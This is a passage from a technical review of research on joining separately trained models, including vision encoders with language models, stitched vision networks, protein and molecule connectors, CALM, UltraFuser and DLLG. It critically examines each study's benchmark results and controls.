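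Introducing pictures 80 per cent of the way through the text training gave scores 2 per cent higher, averaged over six vision tasks, than introducing them after it had finished, even though the 80 per cent model had trained on about 860 billion fewer tokens of text. Part of this gap may come from how Keh and colleagues restarted training on the finished model, rather than from the timing of the pictures. Adjustments to a model's weights shrink during training and are tiny by the end. To continue with the finished model, they had to make the adjustments larger again, which can itself disturb what the model has learned.

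Keh and colleagues also tried mixing pictures and text from the very beginning, starting from random weights. Adding more pictures then made the model worse at both vision and text. They trained these models on only 28 billion tokens and suggest that the pattern might change at larger scales. Every version in the study used a separately trained, frozen image encoder and a language model whose weights changed, so the study compares when to join the two models but does not test whether to join them at all.

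In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on pictures and text from the start, which they call native. They trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters, in two main designs. The early-fusion design feeds raw image patches through one linear layer into the main network. The late-fusion design puts a separate image encoder in front of the main network, like the joined systems above. The lowest loss for a compute budget *C* was proportional to *C*<sup>−0.0492</sup> for early fusion and *C*<sup>−0.0494</sup> for late fusion, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 per cent in both designs.

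In Shukor and colleagues' comparison, early-fusion models, which have no separate image encoder, were slightly better than late-fusion models at small sizes, trained faster and needed less memory. After fine-tuning on visual questions, an early-fusion model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 per cent, and a late-fusion model averaged 46.8. A separate image encoder therefore has no built-in advantage. However, the late-fusion encoders also started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit a joined system gets from using components that have already been trained.

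Another experiment in the same paper measures part of that head start. It compared native models with models built on a language model of about one billion parameters that had already been trained on more than two trillion tokens. The native models caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed training, but catching up on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures could take up to a trillion. A developer starting with nothing would therefore need less training to build a native model, since a trillion tokens is less than half of what the language model alone had used. A developer who already has the language model avoids up to a trillion tokens of training by building on it. The experiment measured prediction loss in fairly small models, and the inherited language model kept learning, so it does not show how a frozen system like Baseten's would compare with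 a native one of the same quality.

Shukor and colleagues also found that joint training can produce specialists within a single model. In some native models, they replaced parts of each layer with eight alternative blocks, called experts, and let the model learn which expert should process each token. Many experts handled mainly image tokens or mainly text tokens, especially in the first and last layers, while the middle layers shared more. This learned division gave better results than assigning image and text tokens to separate blocks in advance. Images and text do seem to benefit from some separate processing, but a model can learn to separate them while training on both.

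## Does success with vision models show that two language models can be joined?

The argument from vision models to language models in the 2023 thread depends on two claims. The translation claim is that a map that needs little compute can convert the internal states of one separately trained network into another's form. The added-value claim is that the converted states give the receiving model something it lacks. Captioning systems support the translation claim, but they support the added-value claim only where one component receives an input that the other cannot take in, which is not the case for two language models.

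### Can a cheap map translate between networks?

Stitching tests the translation claim directly. Take a network *f* with layers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and a network *g* with *m* layers. The stitched network runs the first *k* layers of *f*, then a trained map *h*, then the layers of *g* that come after layer *k*:

*F*(*x*) = *gₘ*(… *gₖ*₊₁(*h*(*fₖ*(… *f*₁(*x*)))))

Training changes only *h*. If *F* does a task about as well as *g* does, then the early layers of *f* supply the information that the later layers of *g* need, in a form that *h* can convert. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places-365, a different collection of photographs, and the combined network still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

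They also cite Moschella and colleagues, who joined an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French, without training a map between them. This resembles the thread's proposed English-to-Japanese translator. The method describes each text by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference examples. Two models may use different numbers for "dog", but if both place it near "wolf" and far from "invoice", their lists of similarities will be much the same. The reference examples must correspond across the two models, so even this method needs some shared material.

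Huh and colleagues see such results as part of a general trend. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality behind them. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer internal arrangements work for a network that has to do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

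They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, its vectors for two observations *a* and *b* will satisfy

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together and *c* is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how events go together in the world, so a picture network and a text network would learn the same pattern of similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information.

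To measure agreement in real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. Dividing by ten and averaging over all the pictures gives a score between 0 and 1. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,024, or 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. The researchers left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

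Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models agree only about broad categories. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour may not be very near, so two models can pick the same one because there is nothing better. With up to 15 million pictures to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew, the agreement score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language stayed stable, because both kinds of model group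 cars together even though they arrange them differently within the group.

This criticism is less discouraging for joining two language models. Six language models from different families agreed closely even on the fine ordering within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found a similar contrast on the Wikipedia captions. The best pair of layers from a vision model and a language model scored 0.143, while two language models scored around 0.5 across many pairs of layers. If a linear map is enough to connect vision and language usefully, translating between two language models should be easier.

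Part of that close agreement probably comes from shared training text. Even between vision and language, the choice of text seems to matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an alignment with vision of 0.184 for a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text attached to 940 million web images. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model several hundred times larger, scores 0.154. Specialists are a harder case, because Huh and colleagues limit their argument to networks that perform well on many tasks. They say that a system for predicting protein structure and one for keeping a car in its lane might share very little.

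*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) raises another problem with similarity scores, which is that they detect coarse compatibility without providing a practical way to build anything from it. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) did build a system, in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*. They froze a series of language models and a vision model trained without text, then trained a linear map that converted the language model's vector for a class name or description into a vector in the vision model's space. To classify a picture, the system chose the class whose converted vector was closest to the picture's. They tested the map on classes it had not been trained on.

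With descriptions written by another language model, Gemma-2 9B averaged 45.0 per cent visual accuracy over four datasets, and BERT-Large, a much older model, averaged 16.4 per cent. Across the models, visual accuracy correlated at 0.77 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in text. These results are better evidence for the translation claim than overlapping neighbours, because the map was tested on classes outside its training data.

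Ruthardt and colleagues then trained a larger, four-layer map on 563,000 captioned pictures. Their system identified 51.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 21.6 per cent for a method that aligned the models using the same pairs but without training a map. Their system identified only 6.5 per cent of aircraft types. This fits the finding that vision and language share categories more than fine distinctions, but the captions may also help explain the low score, since a CLIP model trained from scratch on 12 million captioned pictures did even worse on aircraft.

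*AI Mindmeld* (Golkar, Kovalic and Ho, 2026) lists systems in which language models exchange intermediate states, output vectors or stored attention data instead of text. Two of the studies it cites argue that turning an internal state into words discards information. The translation claim therefore does not depend on vision models alone, but it is harder to determine what the receiving model gains.

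### What can a second model add when both can read the input?

Two vision models that receive the same pictures are a useful intermediate case, because neither relies on the other for the input. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues stitched DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from pictures and text. Each model has 24 layers. Both stayed frozen, and a small two-layer network mapped between them.

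How Mai and colleagues trained the map made a large difference. When they trained it to match the target model's own states at the point where the networks meet, the error there was small, but the target's remaining layers could amplify it. Training only on the final task also worked badly when the stitch came early. With two layers of DINOv2 followed by the rest of SigLIP2, it produced a system that classified 25.1 per cent of satellite images correctly. Accuracy rose to 51.7 per cent when they first trained the map to reproduce the target model's final output and then trained it on the task. A stitch can therefore fail because of poor training even when the two networks are compatible.

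The models stitched together near the end, after layer 22, did much better than either component. On the satellite images, a simple classifier on top of DINOv2 scored 46.7 per cent and one on SigLIP2 scored 53.5, while the better stitched model scored 72.2. Most of that improvement came from training an extra layer on the task. Mai and colleagues showed this by inserting the same trainable map into each model on its own, at the same place, and training it the same way.

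| Accuracy, stitched after layer 22 | Better single model with the same map | DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 69.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| Animal species | 91.2% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Aircraft types | 91.2% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

On satellite images, the stitched model's lead shrinks from 18.7 points to 2.3 when the single models also get the trained map. Mai and colleagues describe the gains over these controls as consistent, but one of the six stitched results in the table is slightly below the better control, and so is another aircraft result from a stitch at layer 14. Stitching also failed to improve on the stronger model when CLIP, the weaker model, supplied the early layers, perhaps because CLIP had already discarded information that the later layers needed. Two models that receive the same input can evidently complement each other, but here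 the benefit is higher accuracy on a task that both could already do. The gain is usually a point or two at late stitches and larger at some early ones, where the controls are weaker.

A vision model can also help a language model that never receives a picture in use. Gan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, trained language models on text as usual, but added a penalty when the model's states for a caption were unlike a frozen vision model's states for the picture:

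*L* = *L*(text) + *λ*(1 − *S*)

*S* measures the similarity between the two sets of states, and *λ* sets how much it counts. This raised the average accuracy of a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch by 1.2 points. Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned in this way, improved from 41.6 to 44.2 per cent on arithmetic word problems and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on five other tests. These figures take the best of three similarity measures for each test, so they somewhat overstate the gains from any single measure. Training changed the language model's weights, so the improvement remains after the vision model is removed. The method is closer to distillation than to a connector between frozen models, and it too depended on a collection of captioned pictures.

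*LangBridge* (2024) joins two text models, an encoder trained on many languages and a language model that reasons well but has learned mainly from English. The joined system is trained only on English data, yet *LangBridge* reports better reasoning in other languages, including some with little text available for training. It attributes this to the encoder representing meaning in much the same way whatever the language. A connector that has learned to convey an arithmetic problem in English can then convey the same problem in another language, such as Swahili. The system should still write its reasoning steps mostly in English.

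This is a better precedent for joining language models than captioning is, because the two components have complementary skills even though they accept the same kind of input. The reasoning model can accept Swahili text but may not understand it well enough to solve the problem, while the encoder can represent the problem but does not solve it. However, the encoder had already learned to align the languages before anyone connected it to the reasoning model, much as CLIP had already learned from captions. Translating the question into English and passing it on as text would also be a strong alternative, since an arithmetic problem loses little in a good translation.

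### Protein and molecule models joined to one language model

The Latent Interconnect Protocol, which Golkar and colleagues introduced in September 2026, connects specialist scientific models to a general language model. They used three models trained on proteins (MIMIC, ESM-C and PGLM) and three trained on small molecules (MoLFormer, Uni-Mol2 and ChemFM). They connected each one separately to three language models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. They kept all the models frozen.

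A prompt contains ordinary words and a placeholder token, called a slot, for each protein or molecule. The specialist turns the protein into a vector *e*, and the connector rescales it to *z* = (*e* − *μ*)/*s*, using the mean *μ* and spread *s* of each number in the training data. At each of six chosen layers of the language model, the connector computes

*δ* = *Wz* + *b*

and mixes *δ* with the slot's existing state *h*:

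*u* = (1 − *α*) *h*/‖*h*‖ + *α* *δ*/‖*δ*‖

*h* ← ‖*h*‖ *u*/‖*u*‖

The bars denote a vector's length. Each layer has its own *W*, *b* and *α*. With *α* = 0, the slot's state does not change. With *α* = 1, it keeps its length but points entirely in the direction the specialist supplies. The language model's later tokens then attend to the slot in the ordinary way.

This connector writes into the middle of the network, whereas the linear vision connector feeds only the first layer. In tests with Gemma 3 12B, writing at the single best internal layer worked better than writing at the input, and writing at six layers worked better still. One slot with writes at six layers also outperformed six slots at the input with the same number of connector parameters.

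Golkar and colleagues first fitted *W* and *b* so that *δ* approximated the state the language model computes for an object's name after receiving a description of the object. They then trained the connector for 2,000 steps on descriptions, yes-or-no questions and comparisons between objects of the same kind. They had about 184,000 proteins and 34,000 compounds available for training, and used set thresholds to ensure that the test objects were chemically or biologically unlike the training objects. Training one connector for Kimi took 12 hours on eight processors.

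The scores here are the probability that the system rates "yes" higher for an object that has a property than for one that lacks it, so guessing gives 0.5. On familiar kinds of question, the protein connectors scored 0.92 to 0.93 with Kimi and the molecule connectors 0.87 to 0.93. These high scores are weak evidence of what the language model contributed, because logistic regression, a simple classifier trained directly on the specialist's vectors, did as well as an improved version of the connector on these questions.

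The language model's contribution is clearer on new kinds of question, because a classifier would need labelled answers for each kind. The improved connector averaged 0.88 on new protein questions, against 0.96 for classifiers trained on answers to those questions. Results on molecules were mixed. Kimi scored 0.89 to 0.93 on whether a molecule's mass exceeded a threshold, but only 0.45 to 0.57, near chance, on whether it was a metabolite. For molecules, training the connector on some questions lowered performance on most of the new ones.

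Golkar and colleagues tested whether separately trained connectors could work together by giving the language model three vectors for the same protein, one from each protein specialist. Gemma 3 4B did worse with all three than with any one. With the 12-billion-parameter version, the combination came close to the best single connector on familiar questions but fell below all three on new ones. Kimi did better with all three than with any one, on both kinds of question. This may show that a more capable language model can combine unfamiliar inputs, though the models also differ in design and training. A separate test, with criteria set in advance, required improvement over both the best single connector and a control that repeated one specialist three times. The results did not meet those criteria, so the gain is less secure than it looks.

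In the test closest to joint capability, the language model had to say whether a given protein catalyses a reaction that consumes or produces a given compound. The connectors had never trained on a question involving both a protein and a compound. Golkar and colleagues took two correct pairs, P₁ with C₁ and P₂ with C₂, and swapped the compounds to make two wrong pairs. They checked whether each correct pair scored higher than both wrong pairs.

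This design removes a common shortcut, in which a model gives each protein and each compound its own score and adds them without considering whether the two fit together. If such a model scores C₁ higher than C₂, it correctly ranks P₁C₁ above P₁C₂ but wrongly ranks P₂C₁ above P₂C₂. It also gets one of the two comparisons between proteins right and the other wrong, so it gets exactly half of the four right. To score consistently above 0.5, a model needs information about the relationship between protein and compound.

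Gemma 3 4B was near chance. Kimi scored about 0.57 with unfamiliar molecules and 0.59 with familiar ones. Its scores rose to 0.75 and 0.80 with larger specialists and connectors that used four slots and small non-linear networks. All the proteins were new to the connectors, and the researchers excluded relationships already stated in the training descriptions. This is good evidence that a language model can relate information from two specialists that never trained together.

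This result does not yet prove joint capability, because Kimi can also accept a protein's amino-acid sequence and a molecule's structure as text. Golkar and colleagues describe using another object's vector, an empty slot and the object's name as alternative inputs. The decisive comparison would give Kimi the sequence and structure as text. If Kimi did as well with those, the specialists would not have been necessary.

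With all three language models, the joined systems also became worse at predicting protein properties when the language model reasoned before answering. By contrast, when Kimi was given a protein's true name as text, without a specialist vector, it improved by 0.03 when it reasoned first. The written reasoning suggests that the joined systems' predictions got worse because the language models often treated the slot as though it contained a name. In one example, Kimi called a toxin "Biotin-16-XX" and reasoned from that name.

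The vectors contain more than a name. When Golkar and colleagues replaced the vector with the language model's own guess at the name, scores fell. Wrong guesses could explain the drop, so they also compared proteins that have the same name in the database. All three language models could still distinguish these proteins by lineage and length better than chance. During reasoning, however, the model may turn the vector into a name and not use the other information. The test limited reasoning to 200 tokens and included answers that reached this limit, so the results might differ with longer reasoning. Baseten's connector suggests that training could reduce the problem, because it needed reinforcement learning before GLM-5.2 would reason about pictures. Golkar and colleagues instead call for language models that learn to use such inputs during their own training.

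### Two-way exchange and paired data

In the captioning systems and the Latent Interconnect Protocol, information travels in one direction. The specialist processes the picture or protein without receiving the question, so its vectors must already contain whatever someone might ask about. Joining two language models has an advantage, because the first can receive the question too and compute states relevant to it.

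Some tasks also need information to travel back. In the tax rule example, the code model may reach a case that the text model's interpretation left open, such as an income exactly on the threshold. The text model then has to reconsider the rule for that case. A one-way connector can support this if the text model also receives every token the code model writes, but the return message is then text. Sending internal states both ways requires a second map, and each model must handle unfamiliar inputs from the other. An image encoder only sends, so its success tells us little about whether two-way exchange would work.

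Paired data is also easier to get for two language models. A vision connector usually learns from captioned pictures, and the protein connectors needed annotated proteins. Any sentence can serve as a pair for two language models because both can process it, just as Mai and colleagues could give any photograph to both vision models. Different vocabularies make the tokens harder to match, but the supply of examples is practically unlimited.

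Those examples mostly teach the connector to translate what both models already represent. But joining the models is useful for what only the first has learned, and the second may have no corresponding state for that. Either the connector must extend its map to subjects outside its training data, as Baseten's seems to have done when GLM-5.2 sometimes recognised Stephen Hawking, or an experimenter must train it on examples of the joint task. Bansal and colleagues trained their connector between language models on such examples, so their results need to be compared with fine-tuning on the same data.

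## What happened when code models and text models were joined?

In January 2024, Bansal and colleagues at Google published a close test of the forum's prediction that someone could join a code model to a text model. Their method, CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models), connects the internal states of two frozen language models. They tried it on invented facts, languages with little written text online, and code. The joined system usually beat both of its components, but the specialist's knowledge explains only some of the improvement.

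### How CALM connects two models

The specialist (A) and the larger general model (B) receive the same text. At every fourth layer of A, the connector converts A's internal states to the length of B's. If A had 16 layers, there would be four connections, leading into four evenly spaced layers of B.

At each connection, B draws on A's states through cross-attention. If *h* is B's state for the current token and *p*₁, …, *pₜ* are A's converted states for all the tokens so far, the connector computes

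*q* = *hQ*,  *kᵢ* = *pᵢK*,  *vᵢ* = *pᵢV*

*aᵢ* = exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*)

*h* ← *h* + (Σᵢ *aᵢvᵢ*)*O*

*Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* are trained matrices, and *d* is the length of *q*. The weights *aᵢ* add up to one, and the token whose *kᵢ* best matches *q* gets the largest weight. For example, if the text is "kx + tq" and A has learned which numbers the two names stand for, B's *q* can match A's state for "kx" while B works on the sum. The connector then adds what A has computed about "kx" to B's state. At each connection, CALM runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with smaller matrices.

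The software adds every new token to the input of both models, so A also processes what the pair has written so far. An image encoder like Flamingo's processes its picture only once. When Bansal and colleagues likewise gave A only the prompt, the system's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 22.5 to 16.0 per cent, slightly below the 16.4 per cent that B scored alone. A code specialist evidently has to process the program as it is being written.

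The connector is small but not negligible. If A's states have *a* numbers and B's have *b*, then *n* connections need *n*(*ab* + 4*b*²) parameters. With *a* = 512, *b* = 1,024 and *n* = 4, that is about 19 million. A model with the dimensions of BERT-large (24 layers and states of 1,024 numbers) has roughly 335 million parameters, so the connector adds nearly 6 per cent. Bansal and colleagues give 1.5 per cent for this example, mainly because they count the vocabulary's parameters once for each of the 24 layers.

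They also estimate that training the connector takes 2 per cent as much computation as training B further on all of the specialist's data, or 12 per cent if the developer has to train the specialist too. The estimate assumes the joining examples amount to 2 per cent of that data, but they used 5 to 7 per cent in the experiments on languages and code.

### Facts in one model, arithmetic in the other

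The experiment with invented facts comes closest to the test that the sceptic in the 2023 thread had in mind, where one model has learned fact X and the other fact Y. Bansal and colleagues made up 25,000 short strings, called keys, and assigned each a random number. Model A was PaLM2-XXS, a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, which they trained to replace the keys in an expression with their numbers, so that it turned "⟨K1⟩ + ⟨K2⟩ − ⟨K3⟩" into "10 + 22 − 24". Model B was PaLM2-XS, a larger model that could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the keys.

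| Accuracy | Specialist A | General model B | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing keys with their numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Arithmetic on written numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic on keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The first two rows show that each model can do its own step, and the third shows that neither can do the whole task. The joined system's score of 84.3 per cent clearly meets the conditions for joint capability set out earlier.

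Bansal and colleagues say the examples used to train the connector covered only a fifth of the keys, but it is less clear what those examples were. When explaining the method, they say the examples were arithmetic problems on keys, but when describing the experiment, they say the examples only replaced keys with numbers. If the second description is right, the system combined lookup and arithmetic without ever having practised the combination, which would be more impressive.

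The scores fit the first description better. A system that looked up the numbers as well as A and calculated as well as B would be right 72 per cent of the time (0.981 × 0.737). The joined system scored 12 points higher, so it had probably been trained on expressions of this kind.

Even so, the practice cannot explain the result. The numbers are random, so learning those for a fifth of the keys doesn't help predict the rest. The test excluded expressions used in the joining examples but may have included some of the same keys. If the keys in the test were chosen at random, the chance that a three-key expression used only keys from the practised fifth is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, and it is lower for longer expressions. Almost every problem would then have required at least one number that only A had learned. Fine-tuning B on the joining examples would have left it guessing among thousands of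 possible numbers.

Joining two finished models had therefore combined what each had learned, which the sceptic had doubted was possible. The experiment is a little easier than the sceptic's version, because B contributed a skill rather than a second fact, and because the two models belong to the same family and may represent text in similar ways. It also doesn't show that the ability depends on sharing internal states. A had learned to write out the expression with its numbers, so a program could have passed that text to B and got about 72 per cent of the answers right.

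### What did the specialist contribute on real tasks?

For the other two experiments, Bansal and colleagues again made specialists by training PaLM2-XXS further. They trained one on text in about 1,000 languages, many of them rare online, and the other on open-source code from GitHub. They then joined each specialist to PaLM2-S, a larger general model, using 5 per cent of the language data for the first and 7 per cent of the code for the second.

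They also ran most of the comparisons needed to support such a claim. They replaced the specialist with PaLM2-XXS from before its specialist training, and with an untrained copy. They fine-tuned B with LoRA on the joining examples, using as many trainable parameters as the connector has. Finally, they trained B on all the specialist's data.

| | B alone | Joined with specialist | Joined with unspecialised model | Joined with untrained model | B with LoRA | B trained on all the data |
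|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | – | 60.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| Maths problems in 25 rarer languages | 18.6 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| HumanEval (completing code) | 16.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| MBPP (code from a description) | 28.6 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 43.0 |
| Explaining code in words | 32.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 | 29.0 |

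The maths, HumanEval and MBPP rows give the percentage of problems solved. The other two rows measure how many short runs of characters an answer shares with a reference text.

The specialist clearly helped with translation. The joined system beat B alone in 175 of 192 languages. That number fell to 115 when B's partner was the unspecialised model and to 43 when the partner was untrained. B with LoRA beat B alone in 82 languages. B trained on all the language data had a higher average than the joined system.

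The maths problems come closer to requiring both models' abilities, because the specialist could handle the languages but solved only 4.5 per cent of the problems, while B could reason but was weak in the languages. Joining them raised B's score by 2.8 points, but LoRA raised it by 2.3 without any specialist, so B could have learned most of the gain from the joining examples alone. Each language's score is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests 250 problems per language, so the half-point difference amounts to about 30 answers in more than 6,000. The joined system's advantage over LoRA was larger on the same problems in widely used languages, at 33.1 per cent against 31.2. Training B on all the rare-language data reduced its score in the widely used languages to 27.1.

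On HumanEval, the joined system solved 22.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 16.4 for B and 19.5 for the code specialist. When an untrained model replaced the code specialist, the joined system still scored 20.1. So 3.7 of the 6.1 points gained over B came from the connector and its training examples, and only 2.4 points, or about four of HumanEval's 164 problems, came from having a code specialist as the partner.

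MBPP problems require writing a program that matches a description in ordinary language, so they draw on knowledge of both code and text. The specialist alone scored 28.0, B alone scored 28.6, and the two together scored 32.2. None of the substitutes did noticeably better than B alone, so the improvement depended on what the specialist had learned. Bansal and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that the gains come from the specialist and not from the added parameters, which is right for MBPP but only partly right for HumanEval.

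Training B on all the code raised its MBPP score for writing programs to 43.0, an improvement four times as large as joining's. But its score for explaining code fell from 30.4 to 18.9 for Python and from 28.8 to 20.2 for JavaScript, though it changed by less than a point for the other four languages. Joining slightly improved B's ability to explain code. The experiment did not include a version of B trained on code mixed with general text, which might have avoided much of the damage. A developer who mainly wants B to write better programs would therefore choose further training, and joining is attractive mostly when B has to keep all its other abilities.

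Bansal and colleagues also looked for code explanations that neither model got right alone. In the example they show, a function raises an error when a value is missing. B explained it as "Exit with error message", and the joined system explained it as "Print an error message and exit", which matches the reference exactly. But the function neither prints anything nor exits, so the joined system matched the reference wording more closely without describing the code any better. They call their examples cherry-picked, and this one is weak evidence of a new ability.

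CALM confirms the forum's modest prediction that joining would be possible. But it was not a clean test of joining code knowledge to text knowledge, because the specialist began as a general language model and B could already write programs. Each component could do every task to some extent, so the code results show higher accuracy on the same tasks rather than the all-or-nothing pattern of the experiment with keys.

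### Letting the specialists share each token

Joining models at their outputs avoids translating between their internal states, but it requires running every model for every token. In *Neural Composition* (2020), Filimonov, Gadde and Rastrow had already trained a small network to set the weight of each component at each token. They combined a general language model with components that contained only the names of cities, people and companies.

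They pointed out that such components are useful only if they contain information missing from the general model's training data. They knew of no public dataset that provided this separation, so they built the components from all their training articles and trained the general model on a sample of 100,000. The joined system's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, fell only from 64.9 to 64.0. Most sentences contained no such names, and the general model already predicted the common ones well. The mixing network also needed guidance at the start of training, because otherwise it gave nearly all the weight to the general model.

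Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Text, Code and Math Simultaneously via Fusing Highly Specialized Language Models*, used the same principle with three complete specialists. Their system, UltraFuser, combines UltraLM-2 for conversation, CodeLlama for code and WizardMath for mathematics. Each has 13 billion parameters and is based on Meta's Llama 2. A single trained layer, the gate, gives each specialist a score based on its last internal state, and the system turns the three scores into weights that add up to one:

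*w* = softmax(*g*(*h*₁), *g*(*h*₂), *g*(*h*₃))

*o* = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + *w*₃*o*₃

Here *h* is a specialist's internal state, *g* is the gate, and *o* is the list of scores for every token in the vocabulary, before the system converts them into probabilities. The gate learned to tell the subjects apart. On code, it gave CodeLlama 59 per cent of the weight on average. On mathematics, it gave WizardMath 43 per cent and CodeLlama 39 per cent.

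UltraFuser was trained in two stages. The first changed only the gate. The second also changed all three specialists, using about 300,000 questions on the three subjects with answers written by GPT-4. UltraFuser is therefore not a combination of frozen models, and some of its ability comes from GPT-4's answers.

UltraFuser clearly beat the best specialist for each test on two of the seven tests. It scored 64.7 against 58.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 53.0 against 48.8 on HumanEval. It was less than half a point ahead on two maths tests and between 0.8 and 1.6 points behind on the other three. Its seven scores average 46.1 per cent, although the published average is 47.5. Picking the best specialist for each test would give an average of 45.0.

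Even this small advantage depends partly on which version of the system Ding and colleagues reported. Their main scores match the ones they list as the best for their training method. Across 12 versions saved during training, the average score on TruthfulQA was 59.9, only about a point above the text specialist. More of the improvement on HumanEval remained after averaging, with a score of 53.7.

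The researchers also trained each specialist separately on the same questions, to see what the new data did without joining. UltraLM-2 improved by 14.6 points on code and WizardMath by 15.8, while CodeLlama got worse on every test. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions marked out of ten, UltraLM-2 scored 6.62 both before and after the extra training, and UltraFuser scored 7.02. This is decent evidence that keeping three models helps one system stay good at several subjects. But UltraFuser runs 39 billion parameters for every token, and the comparison included no standalone model of that size.

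Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DLLG*, kept the specialists frozen, which makes their system a better test of what joining itself adds. They used the general, mathematics and code versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Their gate is a separate language model with half a billion parameters that receives the internal states of all three specialists. At each token, it gives every specialist a weight between 0 and 1, and the system adds up their weighted scores for the next token.

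To train the gate, they first had every specialist answer about 24,000 maths and programming questions. If specialist *i* got a question right, they set *sᵢ* = 1, and otherwise *sᵢ* = 0. The gate then learned to minimise

*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵢ (*wₜᵢ* − *sᵢ*)²

where *wₜᵢ* is the weight of specialist *i* at token *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens in the correct answer. The target is the same at every token of an answer. The gate in effect learns to estimate, from the text so far, which specialists would get the question right, and nothing in its training says who should write which token. In an example that Li and colleagues show, the maths model nevertheless dominates while the system reasons about a programming problem, and the code model takes over when it writes the program.

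| Percentage solved | Best single model for that test | EmbedLLM, a router | DLLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.8 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval | 64.6 | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| MBPP | 53.6 | 49.2 | 52.6 |
| Code-R1 (programming problems) | 15.3 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 49.8 | 47.4 | 49.6 |

DLLG beat every other way of combining the models that Li and colleagues tried, and its average was far above the 41.0 of the best single model. That helps anyone who doesn't know in advance what users will ask. But sending each whole test to the model that does best on it would have scored 49.8, so nearly all of the benefit comes from covering more kinds of task. With smaller models of half a billion parameters, DLLG averaged 33.8, below the 35.0 from choosing the best model for each test. On HumanEval it solved 45.7 per cent of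 the problems, while the code model alone solved 54.9 per cent.

Code-R1 is the exception, with a gain of 4.7 points over the best single model. The router EmbedLLM, which chooses one model for each question, gained 3.0 points there. The three models must therefore solve different problems, and well over half of the 4.7-point gain could come from better choices of model. The remaining 1.7 points might come from models complementing each other within a single answer. Li and colleagues trained the gate on Code-R1's own training questions. Testing it on unfamiliar problems of the same kind would show whether the gain is general.

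### Exchanging caches instead of text

More recent work has returned to using internal states, specifically the key-value cache. When a language model processes a token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens. They play the same role as *k* and *v* in CALM's cross-attention. Together, the keys and values for a whole prompt form the model's internal representation of it.

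Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a connector that lets one model, the receiver, use the cache of another, the sharer. For each layer *n*, it changes the receiver's cache *Cₙ* to

*Cₙ* + *Fₙ*(*Cₙ*, *Sₘ*)

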